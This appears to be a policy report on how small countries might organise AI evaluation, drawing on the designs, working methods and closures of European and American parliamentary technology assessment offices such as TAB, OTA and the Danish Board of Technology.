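In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticised the new institutes from the perspective of the global South. They argue that members of the International Network look only at frontier models and at dangers such as biological and cyber misuse or loss of control, and that their job does not include checking the systems that now allocate welfare, score children or guide farmers. Rich countries have other auditors and regulators to do some of this checking. In much of the global South, the frontier institute may be the only evaluator, so a country that copies the British model could leave its most consequential systems unexamined.

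The criticism comes from people who sell and conduct the kind of audit they recommend, and several of the cases they count are their own. Their count also covers only published work, so it misses internal reviews. Still, the child-welfare audit is strong evidence that a serious fault can go unnoticed in a system that scores millions of people. The authors' practical point that auditors can learn most of what they need from outcomes, and rarely need a model's weights, should also appeal to a small country.

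*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a version of the same argument in Germany. Bitkom wants the new institute to concentrate on frontier threats to national security, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, employment, healthcare and policing as well. Pralle and colleagues report that the industry wants a narrow remit because competent authorities already handle labour law, consumer protection and data protection. That argument is reasonable in Germany but much weaker in a country where those authorities are missing or have nobody who can test software.

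*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institute that would test models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The paper also calls for benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, tied to a warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, including in languages that few others monitor, such as Kiswahili and Oromo.

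The proposal includes both kinds of work but doesn't rank them for when money runs short, as it probably will. By its figures, Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and only 11 of 41 African countries surveyed showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Testing locally developed models would also miss many finished systems. The designers of the Latin American child-welfare software, for example, worked with an academic centre on another continent. An institute of this kind would need a remit that covers any system used in its region, wherever it came from.

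### Informed dependence

Most smaller states will keep relying on foreign AI whatever they test. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers them four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, pool resources with other countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers. For countries that align, it recommends "informed dependence", which means putting the terms in writing, understanding what they are giving up and getting, monitoring the risks and keeping a way out. To keep that way out, it recommends maintaining enough technical skill at home to integrate, monitor and evaluate foreign systems.

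Suppose a ministry runs a benefits chatbot on an American model. It could collect 300 real questions, have caseworkers write correct answers, and test the chatbot on them after every update. Twice a year, it could run the same test on an open-weight alternative. 300 questions would be enough to reveal a large drop in quality. If the supplier raised its prices or lost permission to serve foreign customers, the ministry would already know roughly how much worse the alternative was.

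Chatham House's main example is the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital, energy and location to negotiate good terms. Other states may offer computing power in exchange for access. A country with little to trade will get worse terms, but it can still learn to judge what it buys, since that doesn't require a foreign company's agreement. This goal is modest, because achieving it would not enable a government to determine whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen.

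### Choosing what to test

A small evaluator can compare possible tests by asking four things: how much harm the country could suffer, whether anyone else tests for it, whether local knowledge would make the test better, and whether the result could change a decision. Here is how a country with eight testers might answer for four candidates:

| Possible test | Harm to this country | Who else tests for it | Value of local knowledge | Decision it could change |
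|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a new frontier model help make a biological weapon? | Extreme, but uncertain | Developers, large institutes, specialist groups | Low | Health preparedness, screening of DNA orders |
| Can it break into the software that runs our water plants? | High | Others test general hacking skill, not these plants | High | Which plants to patch or disconnect first |
| Does it give correct benefits advice in our language? | Moderate, but affects many people | Few or none | Very high | Which model to buy, and when staff must check answers |
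| Does our hospital triage tool miss some groups of patients? | High for those patients | Usually nobody | High | Whether to recalibrate or withdraw the tool |

A test that can't change any decision is no use to the government, however large the harm, so the last column can rule out a test by itself. For that reason, adding up points for each answer would be a mistake. Someone also needs to be responsible for the decision that a test informs. Wählisch warns that without a formal route from evaluation to action, an institute could do impressive research that changes nothing.

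The column on other testers also needs checking, because an outside body may cover a risk without covering this country's share of it. Pralle and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the Union's market, not by any single member state's exposure. A danger concentrated in one small member state could therefore get little attention in Brussels.

Given these answers, the country might assign three people to the triage tool, two to the benefits chatbot and two to the water plants. The eighth person would follow foreign work on biological risks, ask partners for unpublished results and judge whether their conclusions are sound. If those partners stopped sharing, the country would have a much stronger reason to run its own tests for biological risks, but eight people could not do so safely without outside help.

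## Whom technology assessment offices serve and how they work

If a minister decides which tests a small evaluator runs, the evaluator may never examine the ministry's own triage tool, but if the evaluators decide alone, politicians may ignore their findings. Technology assessment offices have faced this problem for decades, and European countries have dealt with it in very different ways.

### Who takes part in running an office

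*TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) describes a technology assessment office as a broker between parliament, government, science and society. Even an office inside a parliament needs the other three, because scientists supply and check much of its material, ministries hold information relevant to its work, and citizens and interest groups have to regard it as fair.

To compare offices, they looked at nine features of each. Six concern the office as a whole: its clients, funding, evaluators, board, work programme and staff. The other three concern single projects: who does the work, who else takes part, and who advises or reviews. They judged how strongly each of the four groups was involved in every feature, then added up the scores. Four groups can combine in 15 ways, and the offices they studied used five:

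| Who takes part in running the office | Where, in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Mainly parliament | Finland, France, Greece, Italy |
| Parliament and science | Germany, Catalonia, United Kingdom, European Parliament, and the American office that closed in 1995 |
| Parliament, science and society | Flanders (until 2012), Denmark (from 2012) |
| Science and government | Austria |
| All four | Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, and the American Government Accountability Office |

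The European Parliament's office is a borderline case. The study's summary puts it in the second group, but the final chapter puts it in the first.

The editors warn that the scores are partly subjective, and the offices' representatives helped to check them. The sum also weights all nine features equally, so controlling the budget counts no more than helping to review projects. The models therefore show who is involved, but not who makes the final decisions. In Germany, for instance, scientists do the research, but parliament pays for it, chooses the topics and decides whether to accept the reports.

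Earlier researchers called the Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss offices "independent institutes", partly because no serving members of parliament sit on their boards. The label is misleading because, as Ganzevles and van Est point out, these offices depend on the government for funding. All three countries try to limit that dependence by passing the money through a scientific body. In 2012, for example, the Ministry of Trade and Industry funded the Norwegian office through the national research council.

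The membership of EPTA, the offices' European network, has since changed. EPTA's *Full Members* lists 14 members, including new ones in Luxembourg and Spain. Italy and Flanders are no longer listed, and Denmark's office is now an associate.

### Five designs

Germany's federal parliament, the Bundestag, hires an outside research institute, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, to run its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). The Bundestag (2025) says in its handbook that it put the office outside its own administration partly to reduce the risk of party-political influence. The institute has held the contract since 1990 but has to compete for it. TAB reported that, after the latest competition, a Bundestag committee voted unanimously in June 2023 to renew the contract until August 2028.

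The same committee governs TAB in place of a board. Since May 2025 it has been responsible for research, technology, space and technology assessment. A small group of rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group, does much of the work and normally meets every month. According to TAB (2026), the rapporteurs prepare all the committee's decisions by consensus, from the choice of topics to the approval of finished reports. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology appoints TAB's director in consultation with the committee. It cannot tell the director what to write, according to EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* (January 2017).

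TAB's topics come from members of parliament. For 2026–27, committees and parliamentary groups proposed around 50 topics. The rapporteurs made a first selection, and in June 2026 the committee approved three full projects and nine shorter studies, according to TAB. TAB's staff write the reports, using studies they commission from outside experts.

The minister appoints the board of the Dutch office, the Rathenau Instituut, but sitting members nominate the new ones, according to EPTA's 2017 table. The minister also consults the national academy of sciences and a scientific council that advises the government. This makes it hard for a minister to fill the board with allies, although a board that nominates its own successors can become closed to outsiders. The institute belongs to the academy, and its own researchers and communication specialists do the work. A ministerial decree guarantees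 its autonomy, including over its money. A decree protects the institute less than a law would, since a later minister can usually change it without a vote in parliament.

Norway's government appoints the 15 members of the Norwegian Board of Technology to four-year terms and can reappoint them once. Anyone may suggest candidates, and the research council supplies a list of 25. Members of parliament are not eligible. In 2012, nine of the 15 members came from universities and research institutes, and most of the others came from industry. All served as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers.

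Once appointed, the Norwegian board is free to choose its own projects. Every two years it asks researchers, companies, officials, politicians and the public for ideas, and typically gets 60 to 80. It examines about 20 of them closely, consults members of parliament informally, and turns 8 to 12 into projects. It can also add a project at any meeting, and it keeps some capacity free for unexpected topics. A secretariat of nine people runs the projects and does most of the writing.

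The Swiss office, TA-SWISS, contracts out its studies. It has been a foundation since October 2016, with a council of six people from politics and academia. A steering committee of about 15 chooses the projects and the research group for each. For every project, a new group of 10 to 20 specialists reviews the plan, the interim results and the final report. This arrangement let the office, which had only five full-time posts in 2017, cover subjects in which it had no specialist. Some of the research groups are foreign, so they are less likely to have local ties.

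Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment is a research institute within the Austrian Academy of Sciences. Scientists have the most influence over its agenda, run its projects and write its reports, and an international board of scientists advises them. No committee of politicians approves the results. But the three-year research programme follows some government priorities, and in 2017 the institute had to win about a third of its money from ministries, research funds and the European Union.

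Austria's parliament commissions the institute for particular tasks, such as regular reports on emerging technologies. The institute wrote one of these reports with the Karlsruhe researchers who run TAB (Baumann, Gudowsky-Blatakes and Kehl 2023, in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung*). Austria can therefore draw on a German team without employing one.

### An expert group in Norway

The Norwegian board uses expert groups in almost all its projects. A group usually has six to eight members and meets six to eight times over four to 12 months. One board member joins each group.

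Ganzevles and van Est include an account of a project on online gambling. The Norwegian government had decided to remove slot machines from shops and cafés, and gamblers seemed likely to move online, often to companies based in countries where it was legal. The secretariat proposed the subject without a request from parliament, and the board accepted it after checking that it mattered politically and had a clear technological side.

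The project began with a conference at which officials, gambling companies, addiction specialists and a former addict debated whether to regulate. The board then formed a group that included a lawyer, an addiction researcher, a banker, a police investigator and a representative of the Norwegian Poker Association. A project manager from the secretariat led the group.

The expert group presented a short newsletter to the responsible parliamentary committee and the Ministry of Culture. It set out three ways to regulate online gambling, with scenarios for each, and explained why none would solve the whole problem. The board checks the quality and scope of such documents but leaves the conclusions to the expert group, so no politician had to approve this one. The government eventually barred Norwegian banks from transferring money to gambling companies, an option the newsletter had rated poorly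 because gamblers could get round it with services such as PayPal. An office that needed a minister's consent might have found it harder to publish this assessment.

The mix of members makes the result more credible, since a document is hard to call biased when both the police investigator and the poker association have worked on it. But the poker association had a stake in the outcome. Norway balances interested parties against each other, whereas the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, tries to keep people with a financial interest out. Both approaches could be useful in AI evaluation. A hospital's doctors, its software supplier and a patients' group could usefully argue about which errors in a triage tool to look for, but the supplier should not help score the test.

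Because the board chooses its own subjects, parliament may not be interested in them. Alf Holmelid, a member of parliament interviewed for the study, thought most of the board's topics were relevant but guessed that key people in parliament were really aware of only about 30% of them. An official at the research council said that involving so many people is slow and costly. The gambling project probably shows the procedure at its best, since the board's staff chose it as the example and the project's manager called it the best he had ever run.

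### A German report that every party had to accept

TAB's study of large power cuts began with four members of the interior committee, each from a different parliamentary group, who wanted to know what would happen if the electricity failed over a wide area for a long time. In June 2008 the research committee asked TAB to design the study.

TAB started with a preliminary study because many public authorities shared responsibility for disasters and private companies owned about 80% of the infrastructure. Some companies, including Deutsche Telekom, refused to reveal their emergency plans. TAB got information on telecommunications from the federal office for information security instead.

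The main study covered seven areas, including water, food, health care and prisons. Those involved agreed unanimously not to focus on nuclear power stations, because they expected the dispute over closing these plants to distract from everything else and doubted that they could get reliable data. They also did not study in detail what might cause a power cut.

TAB finished the report in December 2010. The rapporteurs received it around the time of the Fukushima nuclear disaster in March 2011, and the press got hold of it before they had approved it. Some journalists used it to argue against closing nuclear plants quickly, and others used it to argue for local renewable energy. One rapporteur then wanted the report to say more about the benefits of renewables and to draw conclusions for an energy law under revision. Another flatly refused. The rapporteurs held an extra meeting, TAB suggested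 slight changes to the disputed sentences, and everyone agreed. The committee approved the report in April 2011, almost three years after commissioning it.

After such a process, no party can easily dismiss the report as its opponents' work. The rapporteurs also watch each other's dealings with TAB, which makes it harder for any one party to steer the research. Outsiders seem to value TAB's reports. In an interview for the study, a representative of an environmental group called them the only unbiased source in the fight over genetic engineering.

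The drawbacks are just as clear. The study took a long time, avoided the most controversial part of its subject and changed some of its wording to satisfy politicians. The changes apparently did not affect the substance, but this account comes mainly from TAB's deputy director, who managed the project. Requiring consensus also gives every parliamentary group a veto, and the procedure depends on parliament's calendar. The rapporteurs met nine times in 2024, but after an early election they did not resume their monthly meetings until September 2025, when they had several finished reports to deal with.

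An AI evaluator could copy Germany's way of choosing topics more safely than its way of approving reports. If all parties agree in advance that a hospital triage tool needs testing, none of them can easily object to the choice later. But if they also have to approve the result, a party that promised the tool to its voters could delay a damaging finding. TAB could settle an argument about renewables by rewording a few sentences, whereas parties would have much less room to compromise over a measured error rate.

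### Doing without an office

A parliament can get some advice while spending little, as Catalonia's did. TAB's *Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Europe*, a 2012 collection in which the offices described themselves, explains how the Catalan parliament's advisory board, CAPCIT, worked. It had nine members from parliament and nine from scientific institutions. Parliamentary officials prepared its meetings, and a parliamentary lawyer was its secretary. When the board wanted a report, it usually asked one of the institutions to write it with the institution's own staff and money.

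This worked for questions that local scientists could answer from what they already knew. When a citizens' initiative tried to ban genetically modified crops, CAPCIT ordered three reports from different institutions before the full parliament debated the ban. It also gathered information when some members wanted to restrict vaccination against human papillomaviruses. On nanotechnology, it asked a research foundation to present work already under way.

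But CAPCIT could not plan far ahead. It had no work programme, and how often it met depended on the interest of members of parliament. After each election it had to introduce itself to the new members. It sent its reports to politicians but did not publish them, so the public could read one only if the institution that wrote it published it.

A board of this kind could probably produce a good summary of research on AI in schools, but it could hardly run a testing programme. Although a university may lend a professor for a few weeks, it is unlikely to donate engineers and computing power every time a new model comes out.

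University groups are another light arrangement. EPTA's *Organisational rules* allow a group to become an associate without its own budget or secretariat if it has a technology assessment programme and the resources to carry it out. Wallonia's associate is SPIRAL, a research centre at the University of Liège, and Portugal's is an Observatory of Technology Assessment. A university centre already has researchers and a library, but politicians are free to ignore it unless parliament gives it a formal role.

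A parliament can also assess technology itself, through a committee. Finland's Committee for the Future has 17 members of parliament, a modest research budget and a permanent scientific expert. It meets behind closed doors so that members can speak freely. In France, members of a 36-strong parliamentary office go further and write the reports themselves, with help from parliamentary staff and a scientific council.

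The French considered having scientists do the analysis and politicians draw the conclusions. They soon decided that this could not work, because turning scientific results into policy is political and also requires a deep knowledge of the subject. Germany has kept the two roles apart for more than 30 years, so the division is possible, but the dispute over renewables shows that it is hard to maintain.

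A committee's great advantage is that its members both study a question and vote on it. But it cannot be independent of politicians, and its members would have to get any test results from someone else.

All these light forms rely on scientists who have time to spare. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2003), in *Shaping the impact*, argue that technology assessment grows out of rich research systems with surplus capacity. In the countries they studied, scientists usually offered this kind of analysis before politicians asked for it. If they are right, the light forms suit small countries with strong universities, such as Switzerland or Norway, better than poor countries with few researchers.

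### Weighing evidence and producing it

Technology assessment offices mostly gather and weigh existing knowledge. TAB relies on reading, interviews and meetings with experts. To study power cuts, for example, it asked the people who ran water systems and emergency services what they expected to happen, and compared their answers with published research. The Norwegian board's main methods are expert groups, citizen panels, scenario workshops, focus groups and public hearings.

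An AI evaluator has to produce new evidence, for instance by putting questions about benefits to a chatbot and checking its answers.

This difference matters when a company refuses to cooperate. TAB could turn to a federal agency when Deutsche Telekom kept its plans secret. An evaluator without access to a closed model can read other people's test results, but those tests may not cover what it needs to know.

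AI test results are also harder to review. The specialists who follow a Swiss project can check much of an argument by reading the draft and its sources. To check a test result, they would need the tasks, the scoring program and records of what the model did, and ideally the chance to run the test again. A country that copied the Swiss design for AI evaluation would need contracts that give reviewers access to all of this.

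Some of the offices' methods would still be useful to an evaluator, especially for questions it can't answer by testing. In a Norwegian lay conference, 14 to 16 citizens spend two weekends learning about a subject and choosing their questions. They then question experts at a three-day conference and write a joint statement.

Suppose a hospital can set its triage tool to miss fewer patients, but doing so causes more false alarms, which take nurses away from other beds. A test can measure both kinds of error at every setting. The best setting also depends on how people value the two harms, and a lay panel could help weigh them.

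### What the offices publish on AI

AI is now a large part of the offices' work. According to TAB's *Artificial intelligence and democracy*, nineteen EPTA members contributed to a joint report that they presented in the Norwegian parliament in October 2024. The report covers AI's effects on elections and public debate, its use in parliaments and public services, and ways to keep it under democratic control.

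TAB has the longest list of recent AI studies among the five offices described above. Its deepfakes report, dated March 2026 in TAB's *Digital society and economy*, covers gaps in the law and possible responses by governments, companies and civil society. Another study covers how public employers could analyse data about their staff without discriminating. A study of AI in education was due in 2026, and the programme approved in June 2026 adds AI agents, health care, the media and the drafting of laws as topics.

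Recent projects elsewhere include Austrian work on public-sector data management, listed by EPTA, and Dutch work on digital autonomy. The US Government Accountability Office, an EPTA associate, is assessing the use of AI in cybersecurity.

None of these projects, as the offices describe them, tests a frontier model. TAB's project on AI and biological weapons, for example, examines which dangers arise as AI and biotechnology come together, and how research policy, regulation and international cooperation could prevent them. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra concerned the same danger, but they measured whether one model would help with biological weapons. A government would want a study like TAB's to help decide which laws to change, and tests like SecureBio's to help judge whether the latest model is safe.

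TAB comes closest to testing AI when it tries out tools for its own staff. Since 2024 an internal group has examined whether generative AI can help researchers search for, organise and present complex material. In February 2025 TAB hired a data scientist to support these trials, and that year it also published rules for its own use of AI. TAB's *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* says the technology could speed up research, but warns that it could also narrow the range of perspectives and increase dependence on technology providers. TAB's trials can show whether a tool suits an office of researchers, but they are not designed to find out whether the underlying model is dangerous.

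The offices' pace also limits what they can say about particular models. TAB has supplemented its large projects with shorter studies and with briefs of about ten pages on new trends, but it will carry out its new programme one study at a time until the end of 2027. By then developers will probably have replaced most of today's AI agents. TAB's findings about agents will last longer if they address issues that change more slowly, such as who is liable when an agent makes a costly mistake.

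## Why the American and Danish offices were closed

The United States Congress stopped funding its technology assessment office in 1995, and Denmark's parliament abolished its own in 2012. Both were among the best-known offices of their kind, and each had skilled staff, a founding law and admirers in other countries. Their closures are some of the best evidence on what can end a public body that evaluates technology, although each has more than one plausible explanation.

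### Why Congress wanted its own experts

In the early 1960s Congress was approving larger and larger science budgets, including money for President Kennedy's plan to land a man on the Moon. The president had a science adviser and agencies of specialists, while members of Congress mostly had to rely on what those agencies told them. Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska complained in 1963 that committees often took expert advice from the scientists who had devised a programme and would spend its funding. A government that judges an AI model by its developer's system card has much the same problem.

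In *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, Kunkle (1995) traces how this complaint led to a new agency. Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on research, began hearings in October 1963. A staff study the next year suggested that Congress make better use of existing bodies, such as the National Academy of Sciences. But Daddario also worried about technology's damage to the environment, and from 1966 he promoted "technology assessment" as a way to anticipate it. Critics in industry suspected that this meant regulation, and some called it "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that the new office would inform Congress and would not regulate anyone.

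In February 1972, the House debated a bill to create the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Some members feared that the office would take over part of their job, but its supporters promised that it would make no policy. President Nixon signed the act that October.

The Congressional Research Service's April 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, explains how the act gave Congress close control over OTA. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early. A study could begin only if a committee chair asked for it, the board ordered it, or the director proposed it in consultation with the board.

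OTA also had powers that most national AI institutes lack. Executive agencies had to give it the information it asked for, and its board could issue subpoenas. However, the act barred it from operating laboratories or test facilities, so it could not itself test the technologies it studied.

Over two decades, OTA produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings. They set out options for Congress without recommending any. Congress gave OTA $22 million for its last full year, then took back $0.7 million. The law allowed OTA only 143 employees, but it reported a staff of 197 in 1994, which probably includes contractors.

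### Four charges against OTA

OTA's supporters and critics agreed more about its slowness than about any other complaint. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University recalled that a report could take 18 months or more because the studies were comprehensive and the peer review was rigorous. Robert Walker, a former chair of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that reports too often arrived after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders answer that its staff also gave briefings and testimony, and that many of its reports were still useful years later. Both sides may be right, since a report can arrive too late for the vote it was meant to inform and still be useful afterward. But the critics relied mostly on recollection and did not count how many reports came too late.

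Critics also accused OTA of duplicating work done elsewhere. Senator Jim Sasser, who oversaw OTA's budget, said in 1979 that colleagues kept telling him the office repeated studies by other agencies. A House subcommittee had examined this question a year earlier and concluded that no other part of Congress could do OTA's job, but it was hardly neutral, because it belonged to the committee that had first proposed the office. In 1995 Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill that ended OTA's funding, argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do the same work.

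Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University disagreed in 2006. He pointed out that the National Academies usually try to agree on what Congress should do, while many members of Congress want a trustworthy list of options so they can decide for themselves.

Events after the closure support Peha. Congress briefly used the National Academies more often, then returned to its earlier rate. In 2001 it told its auditor to try a technology assessment, which would have made little sense if other bodies were already doing the work. But Congress had waited six years and capped spending on the trial at $500,000, so most members probably did not miss the office much.

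The charge of bias did more lasting damage. In 1980 the journalist Donald Lambro accused OTA of echoing the views of Senator Edward Kennedy. The most bitter dispute was over President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, alleged that part of OTA's staff had put discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the technical accuracy of OTA's study. OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, asked three other analysts to review the study. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it. Heritage described the three as unsympathetic to missile defence.

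Neither group of reviewers was clearly disinterested, so the dispute does not show that OTA was biased. But it shows that a review does little to persuade people who don't trust the reviewers. The same Heritage paper praised OTA's independence and called its quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies, but Senator Jesse Helms still called its work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted" in 1988. Peha suggested a structural cause for the suspicion. Democrats had dominated Congress for most of OTA's life, and a party that is nearly always in the minority will tend to distrust an office that works mainly for committee chairs.

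Finally, critics said that OTA served only a few members, and the act supports this charge. The 12 board members and the committee chairs could request work from the office, but the several hundred other members had to go through a chair. This rule protected a small staff from hundreds of individual requests, but it also meant that most members of Congress had never asked OTA for anything.

### Did neutrality leave OTA without defenders?

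One explanation for the closure is that OTA was too careful. The argument goes as follows:

1. OTA worked for a legislature whose members disagreed with each other, and it needed their votes for its budget every year.
2. It therefore avoided recommendations and answered to a board with equal numbers from both parties.
3. This made it hard to attack. The office survived the missile defence dispute even though Republicans held both the White House and the Senate at the time.
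4. But a balanced list of options rarely helps anyone win a political fight. Members respected OTA without owing it anything, so few were willing to fight for it when its turn came.

If this is right, an AI evaluator faces an unpleasant choice, because the restraint that makes its findings credible would also leave it friendless.

The record of 1995 only partly fits the argument. OTA had defenders, including some in the new Republican majority. One of them, Amo Houghton, proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service. Another, Henry Hyde, supported him and said the plan would cut OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million without losing the function. According to the Senate's appropriations committee, the House adopted a transfer of this kind. The senators then rejected it because they thought a merger would harm the Congressional Research Service,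 and the final law ended OTA's funding.

The Congressional Research Service is a problem for this argument, because it is also neutral and Congress kept it. The most obvious difference is that it answers questions from any member, so hundreds of politicians use it. Neutrality may therefore endanger an office only when few politicians use it.

A simpler explanation is that a new majority wanted cuts that voters could see. The Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and as Kunkle notes, their leaders soon announced plans to eliminate OTA. Closing one of Congress's own agencies showed that they would start with themselves, and closing a whole office is easier to notice than trimming several. Packard called it "legislative rightsizing", but he acknowledged in the same debate that OTA had good professionals and had done a good job, which suggests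 that bad work was not the reason for closing it.

The election of a new majority that wanted visible cuts probably explains the timing better. Members had complained about duplication and usefulness since the 1970s, but OTA survived until the majority changed in 1995. But the wish for visible cuts does not explain why Congress chose this agency. OTA was probably an easy choice because it had few regular users, and the belief that it leaned left can only have made the choice easier for Republicans.

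### A law without money

Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA. It gave the office 3.6 million dollars to close down and then stopped appointing its board. Congress could revive OTA just by funding it and filling the board and an advisory council again. Supporters have tried several times to do this. In 2019 the House voted for 6 million dollars, but the final budget included no money for it.

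Meanwhile, Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gradually took over some of the work. Its trial assessment, published in November 2002, covered the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border and drew on advice from 35 outside experts. GAO produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it created a unit for science, technology assessment and analytics with 49 analysts, and announced plans to increase that to 140.

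GAO's growing capacity has become an argument against reviving OTA. In 2018 Congress commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration to study lawmakers' need for scientific advice. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, but did not evaluate reviving OTA because Congress had already been building up GAO. That recommendation gives the Congressional Research Service, which published the 2020 history, a stake in whether OTA is revived.

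GAO's unit also shows that a founding law can matter little. As of 2020, Congress had never passed a law giving GAO the task of technology assessment, and instead gave it instructions in the reports that accompany annual budget bills. GAO had money and was publishing assessments, while OTA, which had a founding law but no money, was not.

### Denmark's closure without a complaint

Denmark had fewer than six million people when it closed its office, so its case is closer to that of most smaller states. The Danish parliament, the Folketing, set up a temporary technology board in 1986 and replaced it with a permanent one, the Danish Board of Technology, under an act of June 1995. The office became known for its consensus conferences, which work much like Norway's lay conferences.

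The act gave the Danish office much more freedom than OTA had. Its governing board chose the projects and methods. The research minister picked the chair and three of the ten other members, while trade unions, employers, local governments, research councils and other organisations nominated the rest. Members of parliament could not sit on the board. Parliament and the government could suggest topics but not impose them.

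The money was less secure because parliament set the amount in each annual budget. In 2011 it was 10.5 million kroner, about 1.4 million euros.

On 15 November 2011 the government and the opposition parties agreed how to spend a reserve for research in the next year's budget. They raised the reserve by 300 million kroner, to 986 million, and covered about 3% of the increase by ending the Danish office's grant. In February 2012 the minister, Morten Østergaard, introduced Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), a bill to repeal the act of 1995, with an estimated saving of about 10 million kroner a year.

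Protests began within days of the deal. EPTA (2011), the European offices' network, sent an open letter pointing out that the Danish office was leading a 5.4-million-euro European project to establish parliamentary technology assessment in more countries. In Germany, Burchardt, Feist and colleagues (2011) wrote *Statement for the parliamentary hearing* on behalf of every parliamentary group in the Bundestag. The journal *Nature* called the plan ill-conceived, according to Folketinget's (2012) list of protests. The environmental group NOAH found it ironic that politicians were closing an office for public participation without consulting anyone.

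The consultation came after the deal, and by the deadline the government had received 106 responses, most of them negative. Many asked for an international evaluation before any final decision, and others argued that the office brought in European money and unpaid expert help worth more than its grant. CO-industri, an organisation of industrial trade unions, was one of the few to respond favourably, and it welcomed the money for research.

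The government answered in *Kommenteret høringsoversigt til forslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, 2012), the research ministry's summary of the consultation. Østergaard, the minister, called the office's expertise undisputed. He said the parties had decided to close it to spend the money on research and to open the field to others, including private organisations, and not because of any criticism of its work. He replied on the question of an evaluation that it would not produce any more money for research.

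In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the parliamentary committee that examined the bill also praised the office as independent, impartial and innovative but recommended abolishing it.

The polite official explanation may hide other motives, because politicians had little reason to insult an office they were closing anyway. The office's board asked the government for an international evaluation in 2010 and again in 2011. In its own review in 2011, the office concluded that it needed to be more visible and work more with the press. Low visibility may have made it easier to cut. But every party agreed to the deal, so a quarrel over one unwelcome report is an unlikely cause. More likely, the office had few supporters in the negotiations, where each party had its own priorities to defend.

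Universities, campaign groups and foreign parliaments defended the Danish office, but none of them had a vote in the Folketing. An office can be well known among experts and still have little influence with the politicians who fund it.

### Life as a foundation

In January 2012 the Danish office proposed to continue as a private foundation, and the ministry agreed. The foundation took over the old office's staff, projects and debts when the repeal took effect in June. In *Aktstykke nr. 65* (2012), a request to parliament's finance committee, the ministry said the state would contribute up to 3 million kroner to cover the losses the foundation expected in its first two years, on top of 4.5 million already set aside for winding up the office. The auditor had warned that the foundation would not survive those losses without the contribution.

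The closure therefore saved little at first. If the state paid the full amount, it would spend 7.5 million kroner in 2012, only 3 million less than the year before. Østergaard (2012) told the committee that closing the office completely would have cost about a million more.

The new foundation had to earn its own income. Østergaard (2012), in *Svar på L 79*, refused it any fixed grant because that would defeat the purpose of the cut. Parliament could buy the foundation's help like any other service. The old office had anticipated this and urged parliament to focus on whether a public grant would still let the foundation start advisory work on its own initiative.

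On paper, the foundation is further from the government than the old office was. Under its draft statutes, no minister appoints anyone to its board, and EPTA chooses one of the members. But it mainly does paid work, so clients have much more influence over what it studies. In the terms Adan and colleagues use for AI evaluators, it kept its judgement but lost part of its design authority. An AI evaluator in the same position could probably test a hospital's triage tool only if the hospital or someone else paid.

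The foundation survived and grew. According to companydata.dk, which republishes Danish company accounts, its revenue rose from 10.6 million kroner in 2013 to 42.7 million in 2023. In 2023 it merged with DeltagerDanmark, a group that works on public participation and climate policy. The Danish Board of Technology's *Merger of organisations* announced the aim of becoming the preferred partner of public authorities and civil society. The foundation was renamed Democracy X in 2024.

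The growth brought new risks. Revenue fell to 33.7 million kroner in 2025, the foundation made losses in both 2024 and 2025, and its equity shrank to 0.9 million kroner, or about nine days of revenue. Its work has also moved away from its origins, and now includes running citizens' panels for the European Commission and management consulting won through a public tender. EPTA's *Denmark* describes it as still specialising in participatory technology assessment and often working with members of parliament, but it has been only an associate of the network since 2017. Although the organisation has been successful, Denmark no longer has a body with a legal duty to assess technology for parliament and the public.

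### A third closure in Flanders

The Flemish parliament in Belgium closed its Institute Society and Technology in 2012, the year of the Danish repeal. The institute's director had signed EPTA's letter defending the Danish office months earlier. The Flemish institute belonged to its parliament and the Danish office stood outside its own, so neither arrangement guaranteed an office's survival.

### What the surviving offices did differently

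The American and Danish offices can be set beside three that still exist:

| Office | Legal basis | Source of its money | Main clients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American OTA | Its own act | Annual budget of Congress | Committees of Congress | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | Its own act | Its own line in the annual state budget | Parliament, government and the public | Abolished in 2012 |
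| German TAB | Contract with a research institute | Parliament | Committees and all parliamentary groups | Contract runs to August 2028 |
| Dutch Rathenau Instituut | Ministerial decree | Ministry, through the national academy of sciences | Parliament and the public | Still open |
| Norwegian Board of Technology | Board appointed by the government | Ministry, through the research council (in 2012) | Parliament, government and the public | Still open |

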